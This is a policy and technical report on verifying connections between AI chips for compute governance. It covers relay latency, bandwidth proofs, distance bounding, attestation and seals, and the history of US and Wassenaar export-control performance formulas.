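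*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* includes measurements that let us estimate the delay a relay adds. On InfiniBand, a common type of data-centre network, a 64-byte message took 2.8 microseconds between servers on the same switch and 3.7 microseconds between servers on different switches. The longer route in a two-layer network crosses two more switches, so each extra switch adds roughly half a microsecond. On an Ethernet-based network, each extra switch added about one microsecond.

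At 400 GB/s, a 100 MB message takes 250 microseconds to transfer, so the extra half-microsecond from a relay hardly matters. An 8 KB message takes only 20 nanoseconds, so the relay adds 25 times the transfer time. But even the shortest route has some latency. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.79 microseconds for one chip to write a small piece of data to another in a GB200 system, where the data already passes through a switch. The table starts from that figure and adds one more relay.

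| Message size | Transfer at 400 GB/s | Total time | Increase from an extra relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KB | 0.02 μs | 0.81 μs | 62% |
| 200 KB | 0.5 μs | 1.29 μs | 39% |
| 10 MB | 25 μs | 25.8 μs | 1.9% |
| 100 MB | 250 μs | 250.8 μs | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the relay chip forwards data almost as soon as it arrives. But a relay may have to receive a whole piece of data before forwarding it, and if that piece were the entire 100 MB message, the transfer would take about twice as long. Sojoodi and colleagues avoided this by splitting messages into chunks, and found that chunks of about 1 MB usually worked well. At 400 GB/s, waiting for a 1 MB chunk adds only 2.5 microseconds. Their largest gains came with messages above 32 MB, and their software didn't split messages smaller than 2 MB.

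Delays also add up when an exchange takes several rounds. When p chips pass data around a ring until every chip has all of it, *SpCCL* (2026) gives the time as

time = (p − 1) × (latency + message size ÷ (p × bandwidth))

An exchange among 72 chips takes 71 rounds, so an extra half-microsecond per round adds about 36 microseconds. That is trivial for a gradient exchange that takes a third of a second, but it makes a 60-microsecond exchange take about 60% longer.

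Small exchanges are common when a model answers users. Shen and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model divided among four chips, which must combine small results many times for every token. Cutting the time for each exchange from 11 microseconds to 2.37 reduced the time per token by 8.7%. They estimate that each microsecond saved lowers the cost of the model's output by about 0.9%. An extra relay that adds half a microsecond to each exchange would therefore raise costs by roughly half a percent. Inspectors can sometimes detect a relay by the delay it adds.

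*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) calculated these effects for larger systems, using recordings of real workloads on up to 4,096 chips. Llama 70B, another 70-billion-parameter model, depended mainly on bandwidth and was sensitive to latency only when it was very high. Some other workloads took almost the same time across a wide range of bandwidths and latencies. The calculations may overstate the harm from a detour because they keep the recorded pattern of communication fixed, while real software might choose a different pattern on a slower network.

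### Relays that many chips share

The theorem also applies to only one pair of chips at a time. For example, two groups of eight chips might each have a switch, with a 100 GB/s connection from each chip to its group's switch and a single 400 GB/s connection between the switches. One chip can send data to a chip in the other group at 100 GB/s. If all eight chips in one group do so at once, they share the 400 GB/s connection and get 50 GB/s each.

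Engineers describe this limit with bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest total capacity between two equal halves of the chips, across all ways of dividing them. Here it is 400 GB/s. A network has full bisection bandwidth when every chip in one half can send at full speed to the other half at the same time, which would take 800 GB/s here.

In its network for more than 100,000 chips, Meta divides each data-centre building into zones and deliberately provides less capacity between zones than the chips inside could use (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*). The ratio of available capacity to what the chips could use was 1 to 7 in its previous network and is 1 to 2.8 in the newer one. If every chip sent data to another zone at once, each would get about 14% of its normal rate in the old network and 36% in the new one. A test of one pair of chips on an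 otherwise idle network could show full speed in both. Latency also rises with distance, and is 15 times higher between zones than within a rack and 30 times higher between buildings.

Shared bandwidth limits how fast each pair of chips can communicate, even inside a rack with very fast switches. A Rubin rack has 2,556 pairs of chips. If they all communicated at once at the 3,600 GB/s that NVIDIA lists for any one pair, they would need about 9,200 TB/s, but the rack's total bandwidth is 260 TB/s. When every chip exchanges data with all 71 others at once, each pair gets about 25 GB/s each way.

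Relaying through other AI chips has the same weakness, because the relays may need their links for their own work. Sojoodi and colleagues ran a scientific program in which all four chips exchanged data with their neighbours. On one of their servers, using two routes per message made the program up to 1.28 times faster, but using three lowered that to 1.2 times. When only one pair of chips communicated, they measured a speedup of 2.95 times.

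Bisection bandwidth doesn't exactly predict how fast chips can exchange data either. When many pairs of chips send different data at once, they may be unable to use all the bandwidth across the tightest cut. *Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies* (2014) compares bisection bandwidth with the rate networks can sustain under a demanding traffic pattern. Bisection bandwidth was accurate for five of eight families of network design, but it was off by 56.3% for one network. A regulator can safely use it as a ceiling on traffic between the two halves of a network, but not as evidence that the chips can reach that rate.

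### A test of equivalence

An indirect route is as good as a direct cable only for a particular job. A fair test would name the workload, the number of chips and the traffic they all send at the same time, and would then ask how much longer each step takes over the indirect route. If the chips don't compute while they exchange data, then approximately

step time = computing time + (rounds × latency) + (data crossing the tightest cut ÷ capacity of that cut)

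The regulator also has to choose a tolerance, such as 2%. The table uses a 2% tolerance to compare the switches in the two groups of eight chips above with eight direct 100 GB/s cables, each joining a chip in one group to a chip in the other. The direct cables have a latency of 0.8 microseconds, and the two switches add one microsecond.

| Workload and traffic | Computing per step | Extra time through the switches |
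|---|---|---|
| One pair exchanges 10 GB | 10 seconds | Almost none |
| Eight pairs exchange 10 GB each | 10 seconds | 1% |
| Eight pairs exchange 10 GB each | 0.1 seconds | 50% |
| Eight pairs make 320 exchanges of 8 KB each | 10 milliseconds | 3% |

If an owner accepts steps that take up to 2% longer, the switches are as good as the cables for only the first two of the four jobs. An owner who would accept steps that take 50% longer could use the switches for all four.

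## What can be proved about a connection, and about its absence?

The comparison of switches with direct cables assumed that the building's layout was known. An inspector has to establish that layout on someone else's property, and the owner may want to mislead the inspector.

Different claims about a connection need different evidence. Suppose an owner says that a fast cable joins chip A to chip B. The inspector may need to know only that the cable exists, or also that no relay sits along it. If the rule is about speed, the inspector may need to know that the chips can exchange at least X gigabytes per second, or that they can't exchange more than Y.

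| Claim | Evidence | What the verifier must trust | How long the proof lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cable joins A and B | Checking both ends, or signed reports in which the devices name each other | The inspector, or the devices' keys and firmware | Until someone moves the cable |
| Nothing stands between its ends | Following the whole cable, or timing replies to within nanoseconds | That the device can't reply faster than stated and nobody has copied its key | The moment of the test, unless cameras or seals protect the cable |
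| A and B can exchange at least X | Sending unpredictable data from A to B against a clock | The equipment at the two ends | Permanently for the day of the test, otherwise until the equipment changes |
| A and B can't exchange more than Y by any route | A limit on every port, or a complete inventory of equipment | Every one of the limits, or the completeness of the list | As long as monitoring, seals or hardware limits hold |

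### Finding the cable

An inspector can unplug one end of a cable between two devices and see whether both lose the link. If they do, the cable carries the link, unless the owner has rigged the devices. The owner could move the cable later, so the inspector may leave a camera or put a seal over the plugs.

A verifier who can't visit could ask two devices, A and B, for signed reports on what they are connected to. If A's report lists B and B's lists A, the reports support each other, but the verifier still has to trust the firmware that writes them and the private keys that sign them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who can read a chip's key could load it onto another chip elsewhere, which could then answer requests as if it were the first chip.

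Neither method covers the middle of the cable, which may run under a floor and through a box that passes on everything it receives, including the devices' names.

### Timing a reply

Cryptographers faced this problem long before AI chips. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) recounts an attack that Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier described in 1987 and that is now called mafia fraud. An adversary relays messages between two honest devices without changing or even understanding them. For example, one thief holds a radio near a victim's payment card while another holds one near a shop's terminal. The card and the terminal exchange genuine messages, so encryption and signatures don't reveal the relay.

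In the early 1990s, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed timing the messages, a method called distance bounding. The verifier sends one unpredictable bit, the device immediately returns a bit that depends on it, and they repeat this many times. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) gives the calculation:

distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

This is an upper limit on how far away the device can be. Relaying the messages takes extra time, so it only makes the device seem further away, as *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) explains. A dishonest device could try to seem nearer by replying before the challenge arrives, but it would have to guess each answer. If the right answer to a 0 always differs from the right answer to a 1, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of guessing 30 in a row is about one in a billion.

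A later version by Hancke and Kuhn turns the calculation into a pass mark. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives it as

longest acceptable time = (2 × maximum distance ÷ signal speed) + maximum processing time

Signals in a cable travel about 0.2 metres per nanosecond, so a two-metre cable takes 20 nanoseconds there and back. If the round-trip measurement could be wrong by 10 nanoseconds, the distance could be wrong by

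0.2 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1 metre

If the timing measurement has an error of 10 nanoseconds, a relay that adds less than that to the round trip could go unnoticed. The verifier would easily detect an ordinary network switch, which adds roughly half a microsecond in each direction, or a hundred times the error over a round trip. But a simple signal amplifier can add far less than 10 nanoseconds, and a splitter that sends a copy of the signal elsewhere need not delay the original at all.

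An owner can also shorten the cable to hide the delay from a relay. Replacing a declared two-metre cable with a one-metre cable saves 10 nanoseconds, which the relay can use. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* describes a similar method, in which someone speeds up the device's processing and uses the time saved to hide extra distance. Designers therefore keep the messages to about one bit and the computation very light.

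AI chips weren't built for tests that use reply time to limit how long the cable between them could be. Shen and colleagues measured 0.79 microseconds for a small write between chips. If a verifier allowed that much time and the owner found a way to make the reply 10% faster, the owner could add about eight metres of cable without being detected. A precise test would probably need a simple reply circuit in the link hardware.

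Ordinary software can detect small differences in timing when nobody is interfering. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used repeated memory measurements to identify the two halves of an NVIDIA B200, where crossing between them took an extra 15.5 nanoseconds. Their method doesn't need a key from the manufacturer, but it recovers the layout inside a single chip package, where the distances are fixed and the owner has no cable to shorten.

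The verifier also has to choose a signal speed. A strict limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, because the owner might have replaced the cable with something faster. The same 10 nanoseconds then leave an uncertainty of 1.5 metres.

The choice matters more over long distances. O'Gara and colleagues discuss checking a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places. A slow reply leaves the location uncertain, and the regulator can assume the worst. A private fibre avoids the usual detours and congestion, so it could make the chip seem closer than it is to a regulator who converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds. Using the speed of light instead gives a maximum distance that holds for any cable, but each extra millisecond of round-trip time then adds 150 km to the radius of the area where the chip could be.

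Even a perfect measurement would only put an upper limit on the distance between two chips. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* notes that distance bounding doesn't strictly detect relays, since a relay that keeps within the time limit passes. The method therefore suits a rule that two chips must be in the same room better than a rule that nothing may stand between them.

### Proving that chips can exchange at least X

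A verifier can prove a minimum speed without knowing anything about the route. Suppose trusted equipment beside chip A creates 40 GB of random data and starts a clock, and trusted equipment beside chip B has received all of it 0.1 seconds later. The routes between them must have carried, on average, at least

40 GB ÷ 0.1 seconds = 400 GB/s

All 40 GB had to cross every boundary that separates A from B, so each of these boundaries can carry at least 400 GB/s. This holds whether the data went through one direct cable or a hundred relays. Latency adds to the elapsed time and lowers the measured rate, so if anything the test understates what the chips can do.

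The data has to be unpredictable, or the owner could compress it and send less. Forty gigabytes of zeros, for example, can be described in one line. With truly random data, the chance that a compression method chosen in advance saves even 100 bits is less than one in 10<sup>29</sup>. The verifier also can't generate the data from a short starting number that the owner could read, because the owner could send only that number and have B generate the data from it.

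The data must also be new when the clock starts, or the owner could copy it to B beforehand. To know that the data reached B, the verifier needs trusted equipment at both ends, or chips whose attestation is good enough to show that they are running the verifier's test program. Everything between the two ends can belong to the owner. Asking B for a short fingerprint of the data isn't enough, even if the fingerprint depends on a key that the verifier reveals only at the end, because A also has the data and could calculate the fingerprint and send B just those few bytes.

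Clock errors hardly matter here. An error of 10 nanoseconds is a ten-millionth of 0.1 seconds, and the verifier can make that fraction smaller by sending more data. In the distance test, the same error is half the round-trip time over a two-metre cable, and a longer message wouldn't reduce it.

The result applies only to the traffic in the test. Because chips share links, a verifier who cares about sixteen of them has to test all sixteen at once. The test also doesn't prove where the chips are, because a chip in the next building could pass if the owner had bought enough fibre.

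A slow result proves much less than a fast one, because the owner can run other work on the links during the test, set the ports to a lower speed or unplug a switch. If the test measures 50 GB/s, that may be the most the chips can do, or they may be capable of 900 GB/s.

If a rule limits how fast chips can exchange data, a violation is easier to prove than compliance. A single exchange above the limit is permanent proof of a violation, but an honest owner could run slow tests every day for a year without proving that the chips can't go faster.

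### Proving that chips can't exchange more than Y

To prove a maximum data rate between A and B, the owner has to account for every route, including any that the inspector doesn't know about. One way is to put a trusted limit on every port of a chip, or on every connection that leaves a pod. The total of those limits is a ceiling, whatever relays lie beyond them. The other is to list all the chips, relays and cables and calculate the minimum cut between A and B.

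With port limits, missing one port can invalidate the proof that a pod complies. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s per pod, one overlooked 1 Gbit/s management port could carry a thousand times the permitted rate. An inspector who has checked 99 of a pod's 100 ports cannot put an upper limit on the pod's total traffic until someone checks the last one.

An inventory allows faster ports, but someone then has to show that it is complete, which the owner's own list can't do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests following random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspections, perhaps cameras, and identifiers that are hard to fake. The factory's record would still include a chip that the owner left off the list of what is in the building.

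Random samples are good at finding large gaps. Suppose an owner has received 100,000 chips and inspectors ask to see 300 of them, chosen at random. If *m* chips are missing, the chance of noticing is approximately

1 − (1 − *m* ÷ 100,000)<sup>300</sup>

The inspectors have about a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip if 1,000 are missing, but only a 3% chance if ten are.

That works well against a hidden data centre but badly against a hidden connection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad port among 10,000, inspectors would have to check 9,500. The compromised devices might not contain AI chips, and nobody tracks ordinary processors and network cables from the factory.

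Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already in circulation would be a challenge, though inspectors could perhaps verify many of them retroactively. They also suggest that a scheme could exempt people who use only a few chips. This would make the scheme more practical but leave a gap in the inventory, and owners could use low-communication training to combine small groups of chips.

### Inspections, seals and limits inside the chip

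Physical inspection could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that limits based on networking equipment, checked by inspectors and cameras, would take one to two years to develop. They estimate three to five years for chips with built-in limits, which owners would then have to buy to replace their existing chips.

Only an unbroken record shows what happened between inspectors' visits, and this matters because their scheme sometimes permits high speed. At 1 Mbit/s, loading the 405-billion-parameter model in their example would take about 75 days, so they suggest allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds. If the fast setting stayed on for a full minute, the connection could carry 3 TB. Averaged over two days, that is about 139 Mbit/s, far above the limit an inspector would see on the switch the rest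 of the time. A proof of "no more than Y" would have to cover how long each fast period lasted as well as the normal setting.

Seals and sealed enclosures reduce what inspectors have to watch. If a metal box contains the whole pod, every route out has to pass through its walls, so inspectors can concentrate on the openings for data, power and cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. The enclosure doesn't have to stop a government from breaking in, as long as the break-in leaves a trace. If inspectors trust the seal, finding it intact shows them that nobody has opened the box since the last check.

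But chips in large clusters fail regularly, and someone has to open the box to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a particular problem for pods with fixed membership. An inspector could attend each repair, or the owner could leave broken chips in place and accept the lost capacity.

A limit inside the chip that covers all its ports avoids much of this, and the inspector doesn't need to search the building for relays. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer instead, and believe that the owner can't alter the chip.

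According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already count the data they send over NVLink and over PCIe, the standard connection to a server's processor. A regulator could adapt these counters and add upper limits. The weakness is that the manufacturer designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. The same paper cites an estimate that proper on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

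Separate monitoring devices could be added to existing chips, but they capture less of the communication. Baker and colleagues find that tapping all communication between AI chips would mean redesigning the hardware that carries it, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes tapping the data centre's connection to the outside world, which leaves the links inside the data centre unmonitored.

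### What current chips can attest

Attestation costs much less than an inspection, and an owner can repeat it every few minutes. But it covers only what the device can detect. O'Gara and colleagues explain that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's processor may have information about its own connections but not about the layout of the cluster.

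An NVIDIA chip's attestation report contains measurements and details that identify the firmware and driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the chips' security. Most of the report is unrelated to connections. The chip signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into the hardware, and a chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA has since documented a way to report links. *GPU Claims*, part of a guide last updated in April 2026, lists 31 entries for an individual chip, including an optional one for its physical data interfaces to NVSwitches. *nvSwitch Claims* has two matching optional entries, for the switch's identifier and its interfaces to AI chips. A verifier could compare the two sides and find cases where a chip's report lists a switch but that switch's report doesn't list the chip. Neither document has an entry for link speed,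 so these reports support a claim that a connection exists but not a claim about how much data it can carry.

Both documents also include a check for freshness. The verifier sends a random number with each request, and the device signs it along with the report, which prevents an owner from replaying an old report. The report is still only a snapshot, and the owner can change the cables as soon as the device has signed it.

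NVIDIA's verification tool checks a server's wiring only after the chips and switches have passed attestation. In NVIDIA's worked example, a server with eight H100s and four switches passes every stage. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, for an older release, specifies a server of that size with all its devices assigned to one customer. A pass is good evidence about the inside of that server, but it doesn't cover a network card that connects the server to another one.

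For larger systems, the published attestation covers less of the wiring. NVIDIA's March 2026 description of the switch trays in GB200 racks lists what each component signs: firmware images, the programs that start the tray and some of its settings. It doesn't list which chips the tray connects to. Intel's attestation service can check up to eight NVIDIA chips in one request, but it returns separate details for each, so valid reports for all eight don't show that the chips are wired together.

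Encrypted links have advanced faster. O'Gara and colleagues expected chips to need extra hardware to encrypt their NVLink traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes that encryption as part of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, where a chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. VentureBeat reports that in the newer Rubin racks, the encryption covers every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

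Encryption could help enforce a limit on membership. If a regulator controlled which chips received keys, an unauthorised chip couldn't read the group's data over any route, because a relay can pass on encrypted data but can't decrypt it. The regulator would still have to handle ordinary inputs, such as users' questions and training text, which don't come from another AI chip. Encryption also hinders monitoring. Baker and colleagues note that network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key.

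### Why a relay defeats one proof and not the other

Suppose an agreement requires a direct cable from each chip to a monitored switch. An owner inserts a relay that matches the cable's bandwidth and adds five nanoseconds to the round trip. The speed test gives the expected result, the added delay is within the 10-nanosecond measurement error, and the signed reports still match because the relay passes the identifiers through unchanged. The verifier wrongly concludes that the cable is direct.

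Now suppose the agreement requires each chip to be able to exchange at least 400 GB/s with the switch. The owner uses the same relay and the verifier runs the same speed test. This time the conclusion is true, because the relay is part of the route and the test would fail if the relay were too slow.

Relays don't undermine a properly proved maximum either, because a limit on all of a chip's ports already allows for them.

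A wiring rule can also require proof of absence. If it bans cables between two pods, an inspector can't confirm compliance by checking only the cables the owner points out, because there may be others in the building. The search is narrower than for a speed limit, since it covers only the banned kind of cable and can stop at the edge of each pod. But pods that pass could still be joined by a fast route of another kind.

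## How did export rules count connected processors before AI?

From August 1991 to April 2006, American export officials classified computers with a formula that partly depended on how fast their processors could exchange data. Its replacement depends on the kind of connection between the processors, not its speed. Export officials have an easier job than data-centre inspectors because they classify a computer before it leaves the country, while inspectors have to worry about cables being moved after their visit.

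Both formulas were meant for supercomputers, which governments used for scientific and military calculations. Many of these machines consisted of hundreds or thousands of ordinary processors, so officials had to decide how much each extra processor added.

### A discount for slow connections

The first formula rated each computer by its Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list as it stood in 2001, sets out the calculation. The formula counts "computing elements", which are typically arithmetic units inside a processor. The examples below assume one element per processor.

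The exporter first works out each processor's theoretical performance, TP, by multiplying its calculating rate by a factor for the length of the numbers it handles:

factor = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, and one on 16-bit numbers counts half. The exporter then ranks the processors from fastest to slowest and combines them:

CTP = TP<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> × TP<sub>2</sub> + ... + C<sub>n</sub> × TP<sub>n</sub>

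If the processors share memory, every coefficient C is normally 0.75. If they don't, the coefficient depends on the processor's place in the ranking and on a speed factor, k<sub>i</sub>:

k<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>i</sub> ÷ 20 MB/s, or 1 if that is smaller

Here S<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the maximum data rates of all the channels connected to processor i.

| Place in the ranking | Coefficient C<sub>i</sub> |
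|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k<sub>i</sub> |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k<sub>i</sub> |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k<sub>i</sub> |
| Above 256 | 0.30 × k<sub>i</sub> |

Even with fast channels, 1,024 equal processors counted as only about 360. The falling coefficients presumably allowed for how hard it is to keep so many processors busy on one problem.

The exporter finds S<sub>i</sub> for a group of processors that share memory by adding up the channels connected to the whole group. Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit similarly applies to everything that leaves a pod.

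The table shows the result for three processors of 40 Mtops each, without shared memory.

| Connection | k<sub>i</sub> | CTP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s per processor | 0.5 | 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 Mtops |
| 20 MB/s per processor | 1 | 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 Mtops |
| 200 MB/s per processor | 1 | 100 Mtops |
| Local area network | Not used | 40 Mtops |

In the first three rows, the formula works as a capability rule, although speed above 20 MB/s makes no difference. The last row comes from a wiring rule. Exporters had to count processors as a group if they worked together through "specially designed hardware", but not if they were joined by local or wide area networks or by any connection "implemented by software".

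The two parts of the rule became hard to reconcile as ordinary networks improved. Gigabit Ethernet, which was cheap and standard by 2006, carries 125 MB/s, more than six times the speed at which k<sub>i</sub> reaches its maximum. Three 40-Mtops processors on such a network would have rated 100 Mtops if judged by speed, but they rated 40 because it was a local area network.

Channel speed also stopped affecting the ratings of many machines that did count as one computer. The rule exempted the second through twelfth processors from the speed factor if each had a TP above 50 Mtops. Three 50-Mtops processors with 1 MB/s channels had a combined rating of about 54 Mtops, while three 51-Mtops processors with the same channels had a rating of 127.5 Mtops.

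This exemption became more important as processors got faster and the government kept raising the level at which a computer needed a licence. That level was 260 Mtops until 1998 and 6,500 in the 2001 list. A machine with twelve equal processors reached 6,500 Mtops when each processor was rated at about 703, far above the 50 at which the exemption began. Bandwidth therefore no longer affected the rating of any machine that had twelve or fewer equal processors and was near the limit. It could still affect the ratings of larger machines, from the thirteenth processor on.

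### Counting by type of network

In 2005, the United States and Japan proposed a new measure to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The members accepted it unanimously, and it took effect in the United States in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, gives the formula:

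APP = W<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub> × R<sub>2</sub> + ... + W<sub>n</sub> × R<sub>n</sub>

R is the processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second (teraflops). The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops, and exporters needed a licence to send computers above 0.75 to many destinations.

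The formula does not include bandwidth. The exporter decides which processors belong in the sum, and under the guide this depends on the type of network. Clusters on common industry-standard networks, such as Ethernet, InfiniBand and Myrinet, are rated by their fastest single node (one server, or one group of processors that already counts as a unit), while clusters on proprietary high-performance networks are rated by the total for all their nodes. The guide describes the treatment of standard networks as consistent with past practice under CTP.

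The next table compares some of the guide's examples with what each system would rate if every processor counted.

| System | Network between nodes | Processors | APP | If all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-processor AMD servers | Ethernet | 1,024 | 0.00624 | 1.597 |
| Cray XT3 | Cray's own | 1,024 | 1.597 | 1.597 |
| HP zx6000 | Myrinet | 128 | 0.0036 | 0.230 |
| IBM Cluster1600 | IBM's own | 672 | 1.567 | 1.567 |
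| SGI Altix 4700 | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 10,240 | 0.983 | 19.66 |

The processors in the first two systems are equally fast, but the Cray's rating is 256 times the Ethernet cluster's. The Cray is rated at more than twice the licensing limit. The Ethernet cluster is rated at less than 1% of the limit, and would stay below 1% even with a million processors.

Its low rating comes from how its network was designed, not from a lack of direct connections. Cray had designed its own network specially for the machine, and that counted even though each processor in the Cray connects directly to only six neighbours, so data for any of the other 1,017 has to pass through relays.

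IBM's system isolates the effect of the network even better. If an owner took its 48 servers off IBM's switch and joined them by Ethernet, the rating would fall from 1.567 to 0.036 with the same processors. The new rating would include only 16 of the 672 processors. Some calculations would run more slowly on Ethernet, but a job that needed little communication could still use all 672.

Under the rule, a manufacturer could have stayed below the limit by building smaller nodes. SGI built the Altix from nodes of up to 512 processors, and a full node was rated 0.983. A node with 390 processors would have been rated 0.749, just under the limit, and a customer could have joined any number of these nodes with InfiniBand without raising the rating.

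### Why the government dropped bandwidth

In the rule that replaced CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the measure had become hard to calculate, partly because of how it combined processors. CTP also included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for multimedia. Counting these operations could double a system's apparent capacity for scientific work. CTP also understated the performance of vector machines, which the government cared about most, compared with collections of ordinary processors.

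Since 1999, people had suggested alternatives to CTP, from simply counting processors to including memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau rejected them all because they "raised definitional problems" or needed even more of the manufacturers' proprietary data than CTP did.

The objection about definitions is strong because a bandwidth formula must specify which directions and ports to count, but a simple count of processors has similar problems. In its guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to address separately chips with several cores, cores that run several tasks at once, and spare processors that programmers can't use. A treaty that caps the number of connected chips would have to resolve the same kinds of questions.

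The objection about proprietary data is weaker for some bandwidth measures than for others. Manufacturers now publish the speed of their chips' links, as NVIDIA does for its racks, so an exporter could add up those figures without seeing a confidential design. Working out how fast a whole network can carry a particular job would take far more information.

The government's other reason was that it could not control ordinary clusters. China already had some, built from widely available parts, on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. Partly for this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 0.75 and concentrated on vector machines and proprietary clusters that foreign buyers could not easily replace. It expected the change to cut licence applications for such computers by about 90% over six months. This was a drop of only six applications, so the licensing system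 had become quite small.

Ethernet's wide availability is a good reason to exempt it from an export control, because a licence requirement does little if the customer can buy the servers and switches elsewhere. But availability doesn't show how well an Ethernet cluster performs. It also matters less for a treaty that limits what owners may operate in their own countries, since such a treaty could cover a cluster however easy its parts were to buy.

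### What makes a measure workable

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide requires a rating system to be "easy to complete, independent of software, subject to governmental audit", and able to give each computer a single number. APP does well on all four requirements. Exporters can usually calculate it from published specifications, without running tests. If a manufacturer claims in a brochure that certain parts work simultaneously, the exporter has to assume that they do.

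These requirements also help compare rules for AI chips. A capability rule could use either the total speed of a chip's ports, as CTP did, or the speed at which chips can exchange data by any route, and the two perform very differently.

| Requirement | Wiring rule with a list of network types | Total speed of a chip's ports | Speed between chips by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to complete | Yes, while products fit the list | Yes, from data sheets | Only for small or regular networks |
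| Independent of software | Mostly | Yes, if based on hardware limits | Not if the rule uses measured speeds |
| Open to audit | Yes, from product records | Yes, from data sheets and port inspections | Only with a complete layout |
| A single number | Only when combined with a measure of computing power | Yes, for each chip | Only for a stated pair or division of the network |

The wiring rule is hard to apply mainly because the phrase "specially designed" depends on a designer's purpose. The guide reduces the uncertainty by naming networks the rule covers and networks it exempts. That makes the decision easy, but the names stay the same while the products get faster. InfiniBand, which was on the exempt list in 2006, now connects AI chips in large training clusters.

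Adding up port speeds meets all the requirements, but the total doesn't show which chips can train together. Speed by any route comes closer, but it would be a poor basis for an exporter's form. An inspector with access to a building could gather more information than an export official and might accept a harder calculation.

Any capability rule also needs a policy on equipment with adjustable speed, and the guide contains two precedents. If a computer can operate in several modes, the exporter uses the highest rating. But if only the manufacturer can unlock extra performance, the exporter rates the computer as shipped and recalculates after an upgrade.

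Under the first answer, a regulator applying it to connections would count the switch in Scher and Thiergart's proposal at its fast setting of 400 Gbit/s, even while it was on the slow one. Under the second, the regulator would count a chip at the lower speed for as long as the manufacturer's lock held. Treating the two cases differently makes sense if the owner can't open the lock, which the regulator would have to verify.

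### A separate control on connecting equipment

A switch does no scientific arithmetic, so neither formula could give it a useful rating. An exporter could have shipped the processors and the fast network to a customer separately. The control list therefore had a separate entry, 4A003.g, for equipment "specially designed" to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 GB/s, or 10 Gbit/s.

As *Category 4* shows, this entry combined a speed limit with several exceptions based on the type of equipment. It left out connections inside a computer, such as the circuit board that joins its modules; passive equipment, which would include a plain copper cable; and "network access controllers", which probably include ordinary network cards. It therefore applied mainly to active equipment such as switches. A second entry, 4A994.j, placed looser controls on slower equipment, above 80 MB/s.

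The 2006 rule kept the 1.25 GB/s limit and addressed separate shipments. A general exception allowed exporters to send eligible computers to many countries without an individual licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded 4A003.g equipment shipped separately from those computers. Another entry, 4A003.c, covered circuit boards specially designed to combine processors into a machine above the APP limit, even if each board was below the limit when it shipped.

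These entries could make it harder to export a proprietary supercomputer in pieces, but they did little to restrict a cluster connected by Gigabit Ethernet, whose links ran at a tenth of the 4A003.g limit.

### What remains in 2026

Most of this framework is still in force, with higher limits. The *UK Export Control List 2025*, dated 16 December 2025, includes the Wassenaar entries and sets the limit for computers at 70 weighted teraflops, about 93 times the 2006 level. Under its rules, exporters still do not add together the performance of processors joined by local area networks.

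The list's rule on which processors to combine has also become narrower. The 2006 version included processors with separate memories if they worked together through specially designed hardware. The current version requires shared memory, meaning that hardware must let any processor reach any memory location in the system without help from software. A machine like the Cray XT3 would probably no longer count as one computer unless its network provided that access.

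4A003.g is now worded more precisely. It covers equipment specially designed for "aggregating the performance" of computers, with a limit of 2.0 GB/s in one direction on each link. The two directions are therefore not added together, and neither are separate links, so the total across links has no limit. Twenty-seven links of 1.9 GB/s would each be within the limit but together carry slightly more than one 400 Gbit/s port.

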